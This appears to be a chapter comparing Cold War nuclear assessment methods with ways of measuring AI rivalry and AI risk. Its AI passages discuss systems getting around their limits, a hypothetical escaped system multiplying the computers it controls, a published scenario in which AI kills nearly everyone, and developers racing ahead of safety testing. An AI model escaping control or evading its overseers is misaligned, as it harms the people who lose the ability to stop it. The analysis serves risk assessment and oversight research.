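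Santa Fe assumed that a third of each side's bombers would survive, and that each side would have half its missile submarines at sea and safe from attack. The submarine assumption matched American practice, but the CIA had reported that the Soviet Union normally kept no more than 15 percent of its missile submarines on patrol. At 85 percent reliability, a force of 1,000 submarine warheads could deliver 425 with half the submarines at sea, but only about 128 with 15 percent at sea. Soviet commanders apparently expected enough warning to send more submarines out, so the 50 percent assumption might have been right for a war that followed a long crisis, but it was far too high for a surprise attack.

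Simulated exchanges were still an improvement over counting weapons. They addressed deterrence directly by estimating which forces could retaliate, and they required analysts to write down assumptions that a simple count left hidden. Quoting the result without those assumptions could mislead. A claim that 376 silos would survive sounds far more precise than a claim that one country has bigger missiles, but a modest error in the estimated CEP would change the number by a third.

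### Measuring a lead in AI

An assessor of AI rivalry can use a similar range of measures, from equipment to performance. Computing power is the closest equivalent to throw-weight, because it limits what a developer can build but doesn't show what the developer has built. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) catalogued large computing clusters and found about 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. But they estimated that their catalogue covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity in March 2025, making it a far less complete count than Cold War analysts had of Soviet silos.

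Capability indices, like equivalent megatons, put unlike things on one scale. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, combines scores from dozens of tests into a single index by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. It set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model. Differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model with 150 points is not 15 percent more capable than one with 130, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

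A lag in time is easier to understand. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch had earlier estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, seven months amounts to a factor of about 2.4. So the American lead looks like five to one in installed computing power, but about half that when the time lag is converted into training power. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things, as throw-weight and warhead counts do. A country with fewer chips may use them better or concentrate them on fewer models.

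Estimates for open models, which anyone can download, have varied even more. Epoch AI put their lag behind the best closed models at about a year in 2024 and about three months in October 2025. Open models improved in between, but Epoch also changed its method, so the two figures do not show how much of the gap closed.

The most important information about AI sits inside the companies.

| What an assessor might measure | Who can see it |
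|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Outsiders in part, through satellite images, power supplies and company accounts |
| Computing power used to train a model | The developer, while outsiders often have to estimate it |
| Test scores of released models | Anyone with access to the model |
| Abilities of unreleased models | The developer and any evaluators it admits |
| Time and computing power spent on safety tests | The developer |
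| Attempts by a system to get around its limits | The developer, if it notices them |

The time lag compares models the public can use, so secrecy makes it less reliable than it looks. The true lead may be longer than seven months if an American company keeps its best model for internal work, and shorter if a Chinese company does. Voluntary disclosures can also be misread. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, and noted that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still compared it with the total budgets of American companies.

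There is no accepted AI equivalent of the simulated exchange, but an assessor could make a simple one by asking how much of a lead would survive if a rival stole the leader's best model. The leader would immediately lose its advantage in models but keep its advantage in chips. By this test, a seven-month lead with poor security may be worth less than a three-month lead with good security, although the usual indices would rank the seven-month lead higher.

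None of these measures shows how well a developer controls its systems. Suppose two companies have equal computing power and models with the same score on a capability index. One spent six months testing its model and requires human approval for risky actions, while the other released its model immediately and lets it act alone. The careless company may look better on a measure of time because it released its model first.

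The nuclear indices also left out control, and better mathematics would not have fixed this. A warhead with a coded lock has the same yield and accuracy as one without, so it has the same counter-military potential. If the lock occasionally failed to open, it would lower the reliability figure in a simulated exchange, and the analyst would record the safety device only as a loss. AI developers face a similar penalty when a safeguard makes a model refuse part of a test or work more slowly. An assessor who relies on measures of strength will therefore tend to see caution as weakness, and needs separate evidence on control, such as how often a system exceeds its permissions and how quickly its operators can stop it.

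## Estimating what a war would do to both sides

Analysts used simulated exchanges to estimate how many missiles would survive an attack. The National Security Council's Net Evaluation Subcommittee also estimated the likely losses of people, industry and armed forces, and in most years its director briefed the president on them. The subcommittee began work in great secrecy in 1955 and finished its last annual report in 1963.

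A forerunner, the Special Evaluation Subcommittee, had estimated the harm to the United States alone in 1953. It estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 atomic bombs and that American casualties would be no more than 9 million, perhaps half of them deaths. Its members admitted that they had not had time for a full war game, and they assumed that the Soviet Union would have no usable hydrogen bomb before mid-1955. The 120 bombs would have had a combined yield of less than 10 megatons. By 1958, the estimates involved an attack of 2,186 megatons and 50 million American deaths.

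### How the subcommittee worked

The staff chose a date a few years ahead and wrote a scenario for how the war would start. They took American forces from approved Pentagon programmes and Soviet forces from intelligence estimates. Then they played out the exchange as a war game and listed where each weapon exploded. Analysts used that list to calculate the deaths, the loss of industry and the forces each side had left.

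The Net Evaluation Subcommittee (1958) imagined a war that began at midnight, Washington time, on 15 May 1961. An eight-megaton bomb went off in Soviet diplomatic premises in Washington, and another in the offices of the Soviet delegation to the United Nations in New York. Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines attacked at the same moment. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, ordered its alert force to launch one minute later. After 30 hours the staff declared the exchange over, because the Soviet Union had less than 7 percent of its bombers in working order.

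By then 553 Soviet weapons had exploded on or near the United States. They killed 12 million people outright, and the death toll reached 50 million within a year, largely because of radiation. The attack destroyed a fifth of American industry and left another three-fifths too radioactive to use for between two weeks and a year. Almost nobody at the top of the federal government survived except the Vice President and the Secretary of the Interior. On the Soviet side 41 million people died at once, and the death toll reached 114 million within six months, more than half the population.

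The staff nevertheless concluded that the "balance of strength" would lie with the United States. They seem to have meant mainly the surviving forces, as about 440 American bombers could still fly, against 67 Soviet ones. Even this advantage depended on 15 minutes' warning. Without it, they wrote, the balance could favour the Soviet Union, and they weren't sure the warning system would be working by 1961.

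The staff also played this war only once, so they could not tell how much the result depended on chance. In their defence, they pointed out that similar conclusions had recurred every year since the mid-1950s, but this is weak support because each year's staff drew on much the same intelligence and made many of the same assumptions.

### From advantage to stalemate

The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that gets government documents declassified, published summaries of the annual reports in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). Parts of the reports are still secret, so the table has gaps.

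| Report | War imagined | American dead (millions) | Soviet dead (millions) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet attack in 1960 | 46 or 85, depending on air defence readiness | – | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 | 114 | Balance of strength with the United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962 on alerted American forces | 60 | 96 | Soviet Union suffers more |
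| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48 to 71 | 67 after one month | Destruction almost beyond assessment |
| 1962 | War in 1965, either side striking first | – | – | Net balance favours the United States |
| 1963 | Wars from 1964 to 1968, either side striking first | 63 to 134 | About 140 | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

President Dwight Eisenhower asked for the hypothetical 1958 war to include an attack on Soviet cities as well as military targets. The staff aimed weapons at every city of more than 25,000 people and allotted 100 megatons to Moscow. Gerard Smith, then a State Department official, questioned the morality of this and thought it would cause more destruction than the purpose required. Eisenhower thought the amount was about right but refused to go further, saying it would be wrong to "require a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union".

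Eisenhower was uneasy about an estimate of the destruction a war would cause, so he then asked which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. In October 1959 the staff recommended a mixture of military and urban-industrial targets, with a 90 percent chance of achieving the intended damage. Within two years of Eisenhower's question, their study had become the starting point for the first unified American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, regarded the plan's 90 percent standard as a sign of overkill.

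John F. Kennedy heard his first briefing on the estimated effects of a nuclear war on 20 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. His Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, called it "an awesome experience". Kennedy's remark to Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race", probably came after this meeting.

The last annual study was also the best designed. According to the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), the staff gamed a war twice for each year from 1964 to 1968, once with the Soviet Union attacking first and once with the United States attacking first. They held strategy, warning and alert conditions constant so that differences between the years would come from changes in the forces.

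In the game, a Soviet first strike in 1964 delivered 409 weapons and killed 93 million Americans. If the United States struck first, only 108 Soviet weapons arrived, but they killed 63 million Americans. An American first strike therefore cut the number of Soviet weapons that arrived by about three-quarters but American deaths by only a third. This is because the Soviet planners aimed their remaining weapons at cities, where the first hundred weapons kill far more people than the next hundred.

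The staff then looked for assumptions under which a first strike would work. They assumed that in 1968 the United States would have enough missiles to destroy 98 or 99 percent of the Soviet missiles whose locations it knew. They also assumed air defences that let through one bomb in twenty, missile defences for 23 cities, and blast shelters for 34 million people. Even then, they estimated that the Soviet reply would kill 51 million people.

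When Kennedy heard the results on 12 September 1963, he concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate. More Soviet citizens than Americans still died in these games, and the United States always finished with the larger surviving force, which had been enough for a favourable verdict in 1958. But the 1963 report broke with the earlier ones partly because its directive required the staff to emphasise the damage to the United States, and by that standard no outcome was good.

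The staff next studied how to end wars and manage crises. In 1964 they examined a military crisis in Western Europe and reported problems with Allied deployments that McNamara's department had not been considering. James Goodby, a staff member, recalled that McNamara became "visibly angry" during the briefing. On 23 December McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee, arguing that Pentagon offices already did its work better. President Lyndon Johnson agreed, and it was gone by early 1965. McNamara's argument about duplication had some merit, but the White House lost a source of analysis that did not pass through him.

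Soviet leaders had a similar briefing in 1972. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a command exercise at which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. When they asked him to press a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" The story comes from one general's memory, in an interview many years later, but it fits a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study, which found that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

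### How much destruction is enough

McNamara's analysts wanted a figure they could use to decide when to stop buying weapons. They called it assured destruction, meaning the damage that American forces could certainly do to the Soviet Union after absorbing a first strike. In 1965 McNamara set the requirement at a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of its industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of the industry.

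McNamara had no evidence that Soviet leaders would risk losing 15 percent of their people but not 25. He set the levels of damage needed for deterrence largely at the point where extra weapons stopped adding much. In his figures for 1968, 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 percent of its industry. Another 400 would raise these figures to 39 and 77 percent. The standard was close to guesswork about what deters a government, but it gave him a defensible reason to refuse requests for more missiles.

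The opposite aim, damage limiting, was to reduce the number of Americans a Soviet attack could kill. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general working for the Pentagon's research director, led the main study of what this would cost. His team compared fallout shelters, missile defence, bomber defence, attacks on Soviet missiles and bombers before launch, and the hunt for Soviet submarines.

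They moved money between programmes, such as shelters and interceptors, until the last dollar spent on each would save the same number of people. They also let the Soviet attacker adapt to each defence. The subcommittee's games the previous year had shown that an attacker facing missile defences around 23 cities could get around them by exploding 136 ten-megaton warheads on the ground outside the defended areas. The fallout would kill 47 million people in those cities. Fallout shelters would have saved 30 million of them.

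Shelters were by far the most cost-effective way to save lives. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), from the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimated that a national programme would cost $5.2 billion and save 20 to 30 percent of the population across a very wide range of attacks. Saving each additional life after that would cost more. For 70 percent of Americans to survive an attack by Soviet forces worth $37 billion, the United States would have to spend $28 billion, or about $0.80 for every dollar of Soviet forces. For 90 percent to survive, it would have to spend $1.70 for every dollar.

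On those figures, a modest defence cost less than the attack it blunted. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) says the published ratios were too low and that the charts shown to McNamara had about 2 to 1 at 70 percent survival and probably 6 to 1 at 90 percent. He attributes the difference to the official rouble exchange rate, but that is hard to accept because the study priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them for dollars. His ratios resemble the study's figures for a Soviet defence against American missiles, which were 2.0 to 1 at 60 percent survival and 5.9 to 1 at 80 percent. He may have confused the two cases after more than forty years.

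The summary of the 1964 study was more hopeful than General Kent's memoir. According to the summary, the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost. But in both accounts, the cost rose steeply with the number of people saved, and the Soviet Union could raise it further by buying more missiles. As Kent remembers it, McNamara called this a race the United States would probably not win, and said critics would point to the 60 million Americans who would die even if 70 percent survived. McNamara began to favour a treaty limiting defences.

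### What the counts left out

The estimated death tolls were less exact than they looked. *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (Department of State, 1967) estimated that Soviet retaliation in early 1965 would have killed 25 to 35 million Americans. The subcommittee's figure for Soviet retaliation in mid-1964 was 63 million. Soviet forces had hardly shrunk between those dates, so most of the gap must come from different assumptions.

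*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, later compared the government's recent estimates and showed which assumptions mattered. In those estimates, a broad Soviet attack on military and economic targets would kill between 35 and 77 percent of Americans. The low figure assumed Soviet forces on ordinary alert and nine in ten Americans in shelters. The high figure assumed a fully prepared attack, nobody in a shelter, and every weapon exploding at ground level, where it produces the most fallout. One estimate fell to 10 percent if most people were evacuated from the cities beforehand. The compilers gave no best estimate, but they added that most of what the models left out would make matters worse.

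Fire was the largest immediate effect missing from the estimates. Analysts could predict blast damage fairly well from a weapon's yield and its distance from the target, but fire damage also depends on the weather and on what there is to burn. The subcommittee's 1958 staff did estimate that fires would burn 169,000 square miles, nearly 6 percent of the country. Later staffs seldom mentioned mass fires in the summaries, although such fires can destroy more than blast does.

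The assessments also treated long-term harm unevenly. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nearly 2 million cases of leukaemia and at least 2.6 million of bone cancer among 130 million American survivors. By 1963 it was asking for more research on how radiation would combine with burns, poor food, bad sanitation and a lack of doctors. Nobody had a good way to estimate the combined effect, and the models mostly counted a person as either killed by a weapon or safe from it.

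### Nuclear winter

Research on the same neglected fires led official American analysts to consider the climate. In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published an article on the smoke that burning cities and forests would produce. A group including Richard Turco and Carl Sagan then calculated that the smoke could block enough sunlight to cause freezing temperatures, and published the result in *Science* at the end of 1983.

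Government scientists were already checking the idea. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (National Security Archive, 2024) describes a study that Lawrence Livermore, one of the two main weapons design laboratories, completed that August. The Livermore team assumed a war in which about 6,300 warheads, with a total yield of about 5,300 megatons, burned 13 billion tonnes of wood, fuel and other material. They found that the smoke could cut sunlight at the surface of the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more. Average land temperatures there would fall by 5 to 10 degrees Celsius, and continental interiors might cool by as much as 30 degrees.

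The team acknowledged that they did not know how much smoke the fires would make, how high it would rise or how long it would stay up. They also assumed that rain would keep removing smoke at the usual rate. They called this assumption clearly invalid for an atmosphere so changed, but they had no tools to do better. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, tried to rebut the theory in *Nature* but conceded that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter. In 1985 the Defense Department told Congress much the same, and argued that the possibility strengthened the case for its existing policy.

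Since then the argument has been mainly about smoke. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic climate model and found a milder and shorter cooling. Alan Robock and colleagues revived the prediction of severe cooling in 2007, calculating that 150 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet by 7 or 8 degrees for several years. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner countered that in a smaller war between India and Pakistan, most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel. Researchers broadly agree that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cause famine, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there.

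If the severe version is right, a phrase such as "balance of strength" loses most of its meaning, because a large attack would starve the attacker's own people even if nobody fired back. Soviet officials apparently made this point to Fidel Castro. According to Burr and Savranskaya, he pressed Moscow to take a harder line in the early 1980s and even suggested nuclear strikes, until Soviet officers briefed him on what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment.

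### Estimating the harm from losing control of AI

Analysts studying AI can fairly easily copy the first part of the subcommittee's method by choosing a date, writing a scenario and asking experienced officials to play it. RAND did this in 2025 with exercises set on the "day after" an AI crisis. In one, players act as the president's senior security advisers during a large cyberattack and have to work out who or what is behind it. Such an exercise can show that officials lack a plan or don't know whom to call. It does not estimate the harm, because the designers decide beforehand what the attack has done.

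Published scenarios have the same limit. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, and in the other, people keep control. The scenario is a serious attempt to think through a sequence of events, but its death toll is part of the story, so a reader who doubts an early step has no reason to accept the total.

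Surveys of AI researchers estimate how likely a catastrophe is, whereas the nuclear staffs assumed that the war had happened and estimated what it would do. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Among respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 percent. Among others asked about the same outcome coming specifically from an inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is part of the first and cannot be more likely, so these answers are better evidence of researchers' concern than of the actual risk.

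None of these gives a defensible figure for deaths. The nuclear estimates were uncertain by a factor of two or more, but they were based on the measured effects of explosions in two destroyed cities and many tests. A runaway AI system has no fixed destructive power, because the harm would depend on which machines it could reach, what it was trying to do and how people responded.

Narrower estimates are more promising. Suppose, for illustration, that an escaped system doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours. If its operators cut it off after one day, it would hold 16 times as many as it started with; after three days, 4,096 times as many. An analyst could defend such a range if tests supported the doubling time and drills supported the response time. The calculation also shows that faster detection is worth funding, though it doesn't cover what the system would do with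 the computers.

General Kent's question may apply to AI better than the subcommittee's. He asked how much a defender must spend to hold losses steady while the attacker keeps spending. An assessor of AI could ask how much more a developer must spend on safeguards, for each extra dollar spent on capability, to keep the expected harm from rising. If that ratio grows as systems improve, safeguards will fall behind unless their budget grows faster than the capability budget. The calculation would have to let the AI system adapt, as Kent let the Soviet attacker adapt, because otherwise it would understate the cost of a safeguard that works only against last year's model.

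A rough estimate can be useful to a leader. Kennedy would hardly have reacted differently to 48 million dead than to 71 million. He could trust that the estimate was roughly right because his staff had varied the year and the side that struck first, and the outcome was bad in every version. The designers of an AI exercise could earn similar trust by letting sceptics write half the scenarios and publishing the assumptions behind each result.

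## Judging whether either side gains by moving first

A leader who believes during a crisis that the other side is about to attack has to compare striking first with being struck first, and one may be much worse than the other. An estimate of deaths can show that nuclear war would be a disaster, but it is little help in making this choice. Analysts at RAND began working on the comparison in the 1950s, and by 1989 they had expressed it as a single number.

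### Surviving weapons and mutual fear

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued that deterrence was far from automatic, because owning nuclear weapons is much easier than keeping enough of them safe to strike back after an attack. He disagreed with the many American and European commentators of the late 1950s who thought a major war was nearly impossible now that both sides had nuclear weapons.

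The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the United States only ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs, a Soviet attack would still be madness. He assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter imagined the bombers at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, and estimated the chance of one surviving such an attack at about one in a million.

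Surviving an attack was one of six hurdles he listed for a retaliatory force. The force also had to operate affordably and safely through years of peace, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered. Clearing one hurdle could make another harder, as later happened with the Air Force's round-the-clock bomber flights.

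Wohlstetter was too pessimistic when he warned that the United States might at times be unable to deter an attack in the 1960s. The Soviet missile force was still small at the time of the Cuban crisis. His distinction between the ability to strike first and the ability to strike back after being attacked has held up much better than his forecast.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, studied what happens when both sides make this calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war neither wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other will, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling described a "multiplier" effect,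 in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side reacts to the other's fear.

Schelling concluded that a country can be safer when its enemy's missiles are safe from attack, an idea many military officers found strange. An enemy who doesn't fear losing its missiles has less reason to fire them early. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, he argued that a government could therefore work with its enemy to prevent surprise attack without giving up on its own defence.

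*The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, also changed the case for disarmament by showing that a low limit on missiles could make a first strike easier. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker can cut a force of 200 missiles to 100 by firing 200. Cutting a force of 400 to 100 takes 800 missiles, and cutting a force of 800 to 100 takes 2,400. If both sides were limited to 200 missiles, either could therefore cut the other to the minimum it needs to retaliate, but if both were limited to 800, an attacker would have only a third of the missiles needed to do so.

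### What analysts meant by stability

Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to attack during a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither feels pressure to build more weapons in ordinary times. A measure can improve one and harm the other. If a country adds missiles that its rival cannot find, the rival has less hope of disarming it and so less reason to strike first. But a rival that learns of the extra missiles will probably want more of its own.

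First-strike stability is the part of crisis stability that depends on the forces themselves. Glenn Kent, the general who had led the 1964 study of damage limiting, made this distinction at RAND in the 1980s. He thought that nobody could quantify panic, bad information or a misjudged opponent, but that forces could at least be designed so they didn't add to the pressure to strike first.

Officials have seldom defined stability so carefully. Carnegie Endowment (2013) counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear policy review, which defined none of them. Most uses referred to reducing the incentive to strike first. National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a Virginia think tank, urged the US government to agree at home on what stability meant before discussing it with Russia.

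### The first-strike stability index

Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler published their index in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). Kent had long objected to the usual test of deterrence, which compared starting a war with staying at peace and so always made an attack look foolish. In his RAND memoir, he explains that a leader in a crisis would compare attacking with waiting, and that waiting might mean absorbing the enemy's first strike. The expected loss from waiting is the loss from going second multiplied by the chance that the enemy attacks.

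The calculation begins by simulating a first strike by each side. The attacker aims at the most rewarding targets first, starting with submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. It stops when destroying more weapons would prevent too little damage at home, and uses its remaining weapons against the other country's "value", meaning its people, war industry, leadership and forces for fighting abroad. The victim retaliates with whatever weapons have survived.

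Next, the analysts converted each side's warheads into a percentage of value destroyed. They estimated that 2,000 weapons would destroy about 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, which was more spread out.

They then gave each side a cost:

cost = damage to oneself + weight × (1 − damage to the opponent)

The second term adds to a side's cost for the share of the opponent it fails to destroy. Kent set the weight at 0.3, reasoning that any government would care more about its own losses. If each side destroys 70 percent of the other, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

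Each country gets two costs, one for going first and one for going second. The index multiplies the two countries' ratios:

index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

An index of 1 means neither side would gain anything by going first, and an index of 0 means one side could avoid all loss by doing so.

If a leader loses nothing when peace holds, as Kent assumed, each ratio also shows how likely the leader must think an enemy attack is before striking first looks better than waiting. At a ratio of 0.5, the leader would have to think an attack at least 50 percent likely, and at lower ratios a smaller probability would be enough.

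A made-up case shows how much the index depends on the weight. Two identical countries have large arsenals, and the one that strikes first loses 40 percent of its value and destroys 80 percent of its opponent's. With a weight of 0.3, the cost of going first is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.46, and the cost of going second is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.98. The ratio is 0.47 for both countries, so the index is 0.47 × 0.47, or 0.22. If the countries have small arsenals instead, the first striker loses 10 percent and destroys 30 percent.

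| Weight on damage to the opponent | Index with large arsenals | Index with small arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

An analyst who cares only about damage at home would rate the large arsenals more stable, while one who uses Kent's weight would rate the small ones more stable. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.17, even though the forces are the same. With small arsenals neither side can do much damage to the other, so a high weight adds a large penalty to both costs and makes them look alike.

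Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, examined this weakness in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (1997). He found that the weight made little difference when each side had 1,000 missiles with three warheads apiece, and more difference with fewer missiles or single warheads. He also noted that adding the two terms has no firm basis, because they fall on different countries. Analysts could use the difference between the costs instead of the ratio, with similar results. Some Russian analysts looked only at the cost of going second, and their results disagreed sharply with the American ones.

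Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, questioned the assumption that peace involves no loss. A government that badly wants to damage its opponent counts peace as a loss too, because peace leaves the opponent unharmed. In one of his cases, the government's loss was 0.33 if it struck first, 0.38 if there was peace and 0.74 if it was struck first. A government certain of striking first would choose war. But uncertainty about who would strike first can keep the peace, because the government then has to average 0.33 and 0.74, weighted by the chance of each, and peace is better unless its chance of striking first exceeds 88 percent.

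### What the index showed

Kent's team used the index mainly to compare one set of forces with another. This is safer because a flaw in the formula affects both. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), an earlier version of the work, found no great instability in the forces of the time. It also found that cutting those forces would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side kept them mattered more than the totals. For instance, if a country halves its submarine fleet without keeping a larger share at sea, an attacker can destroy much of what remains in port.

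Some findings annoyed people on every side of the debate. Sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on runway alert raised the index, even though it looks like preparation for war, because it left the enemy less to gain from a surprise attack. Kent's team decided not to emphasise the finding that even some cheating on a treaty could help, since an attacker can't target hidden missiles.

The work was most useful on missile defence. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed defences that would make nuclear missiles useless, and his supporters claimed they would improve stability. Kent worked through an example in which each side could stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union fires 5,000 accurate warheads, five at each of 1,000 American silos. About a quarter get through, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying its silo, and roughly 400 silos survive with 800 warheads. American submarines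 carry another 3,000, so the United States can retaliate with 3,800 warheads, all of which Soviet defences can stop.

If the United States struck first instead, Soviet defences would stop all 1,500 accurate US warheads. The Soviet Union would reply with 7,000 warheads, of which 3,200 would get through. So the Soviet Union could survive a missile war only if it started one. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may be strong enough to stop a weakened retaliation, which makes striking first more tempting. The index was lowest where both sides had moderate defences, and recovered where both had very strong ones. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that building defences in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode stability.

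Kent once presented these results to a senior official in Reagan's missile defence programme. The official pointed to a spot on the chart near the point of lowest stability and said that this was where the United States wanted to be.

A high index could still be falsely reassuring. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) thought leaders might strike out of desperation or fatalism rather than calculation. A leader who has decided that war is certain will strike first even when the advantage is slight.

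### The dispute over mutual vulnerability

If neither side could gain by striking first, it was unclear why either should keep competing. In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, Robert McNamara said that neither country could acquire the means to disarm the other, and that each build-up would only provoke a matching one. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the argument more fully in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). In his view, no policy could change the two sides' mutual vulnerability. Once each could destroy the other, an extra thousand warheads had no military use, and leaders who understood this would be cautious whatever the missile counts.

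James Schlesinger accepted that both countries were vulnerable but denied that this ended the competition. As Secretary of Defense in 1974, he announced that American planners were preparing options for smaller nuclear strikes. A president who could respond to a limited attack only by destroying Soviet cities, and losing American ones in return, might not respond at all, and Soviet leaders might count on that. Schlesinger also wanted other governments to see the two forces as roughly equal, since allies might lose confidence in a United States that looked weaker, even if it could still retaliate.

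Andrew Marshall's reasons had more to do with how governments behave. In *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* (1972), a study for RAND, he doubted that each side simply reacted to the other. He argued that Soviet forces grew out of the habits, budgets and rivalries of Soviet organisations, which had never accepted the American theory of deterrence. He expected the competition to last for decades and thought the United States should look for the areas where it could compete most cheaply. Others pointed to the Soviet Union's large, accurate missiles, civil defence programme and missile defences around Moscow as signs that its leaders were preparing to fight a nuclear war.

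Henry Kissinger took both positions at different times. In 1974, just after arms talks in Moscow, he dismissed strategic superiority as meaningless. In 1979 he said that American superiority had been valuable and that Soviet superiority would be worrying (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). By then the balance had shifted, and his job no longer involved defending his own negotiations, as it had in 1974.

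The records are a better guide than the speeches. In her Princeton dissertation, *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) examined how American and Soviet decision-makers responded as mutual vulnerability grew. She found that the technical conditions for a lasting stalemate were in place by the early to mid-1960s, but that neither government ever agreed clearly and consistently that the stalemate would last. Each kept looking for a way out by building new forces or changing its strategy.

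This counts against the common story that Washington accepted mutual vulnerability and Moscow rejected it. It also partly reconciles the two camps. A leader can know that a war today would destroy both countries and still hope that better missiles or defences will change this in ten years. By 1968 official studies in both capitals had pointed to a stalemate, but both countries went on buying more accurate weapons. Jervis was probably right about the military facts, and Marshall was probably right about how governments would respond to them.

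Milne notes that official estimates of nuclear exchanges remain hard to obtain, both American ones made after the early 1960s and Soviet ones from the entire Cold War, so historians often have to infer what leaders believed from what they bought. She also interviewed American and Chinese experts and former officials about their countries' rivalry. Both sides seemed to accept that they were currently vulnerable, but neither was sure they would remain so.

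### Racing to build AI

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a first strike is finishing first, and rivals are tempted to skip tests to get there. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In the model, several teams compete and only the winner's system matters. Each team gets a random capability and then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus a team's "enmity" to each losing team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.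 Enmity is much like the weight in Kent's formula, since both measure how much one side minds the other doing well.

The three researchers then worked out what each team would do if every team chose its best response to the others. More teams and more enmity both made disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table gives their formulas and the results for two races between two teams. In race A, capability ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1. In race B, capability ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5.

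| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Average chance of disaster, race A | Average chance of disaster, race B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Range of capability ÷ (number of teams × enmity) | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | Own capability ÷ (1 + enmity × number of rivals) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the second team ÷ enmity | 42% | 42% |

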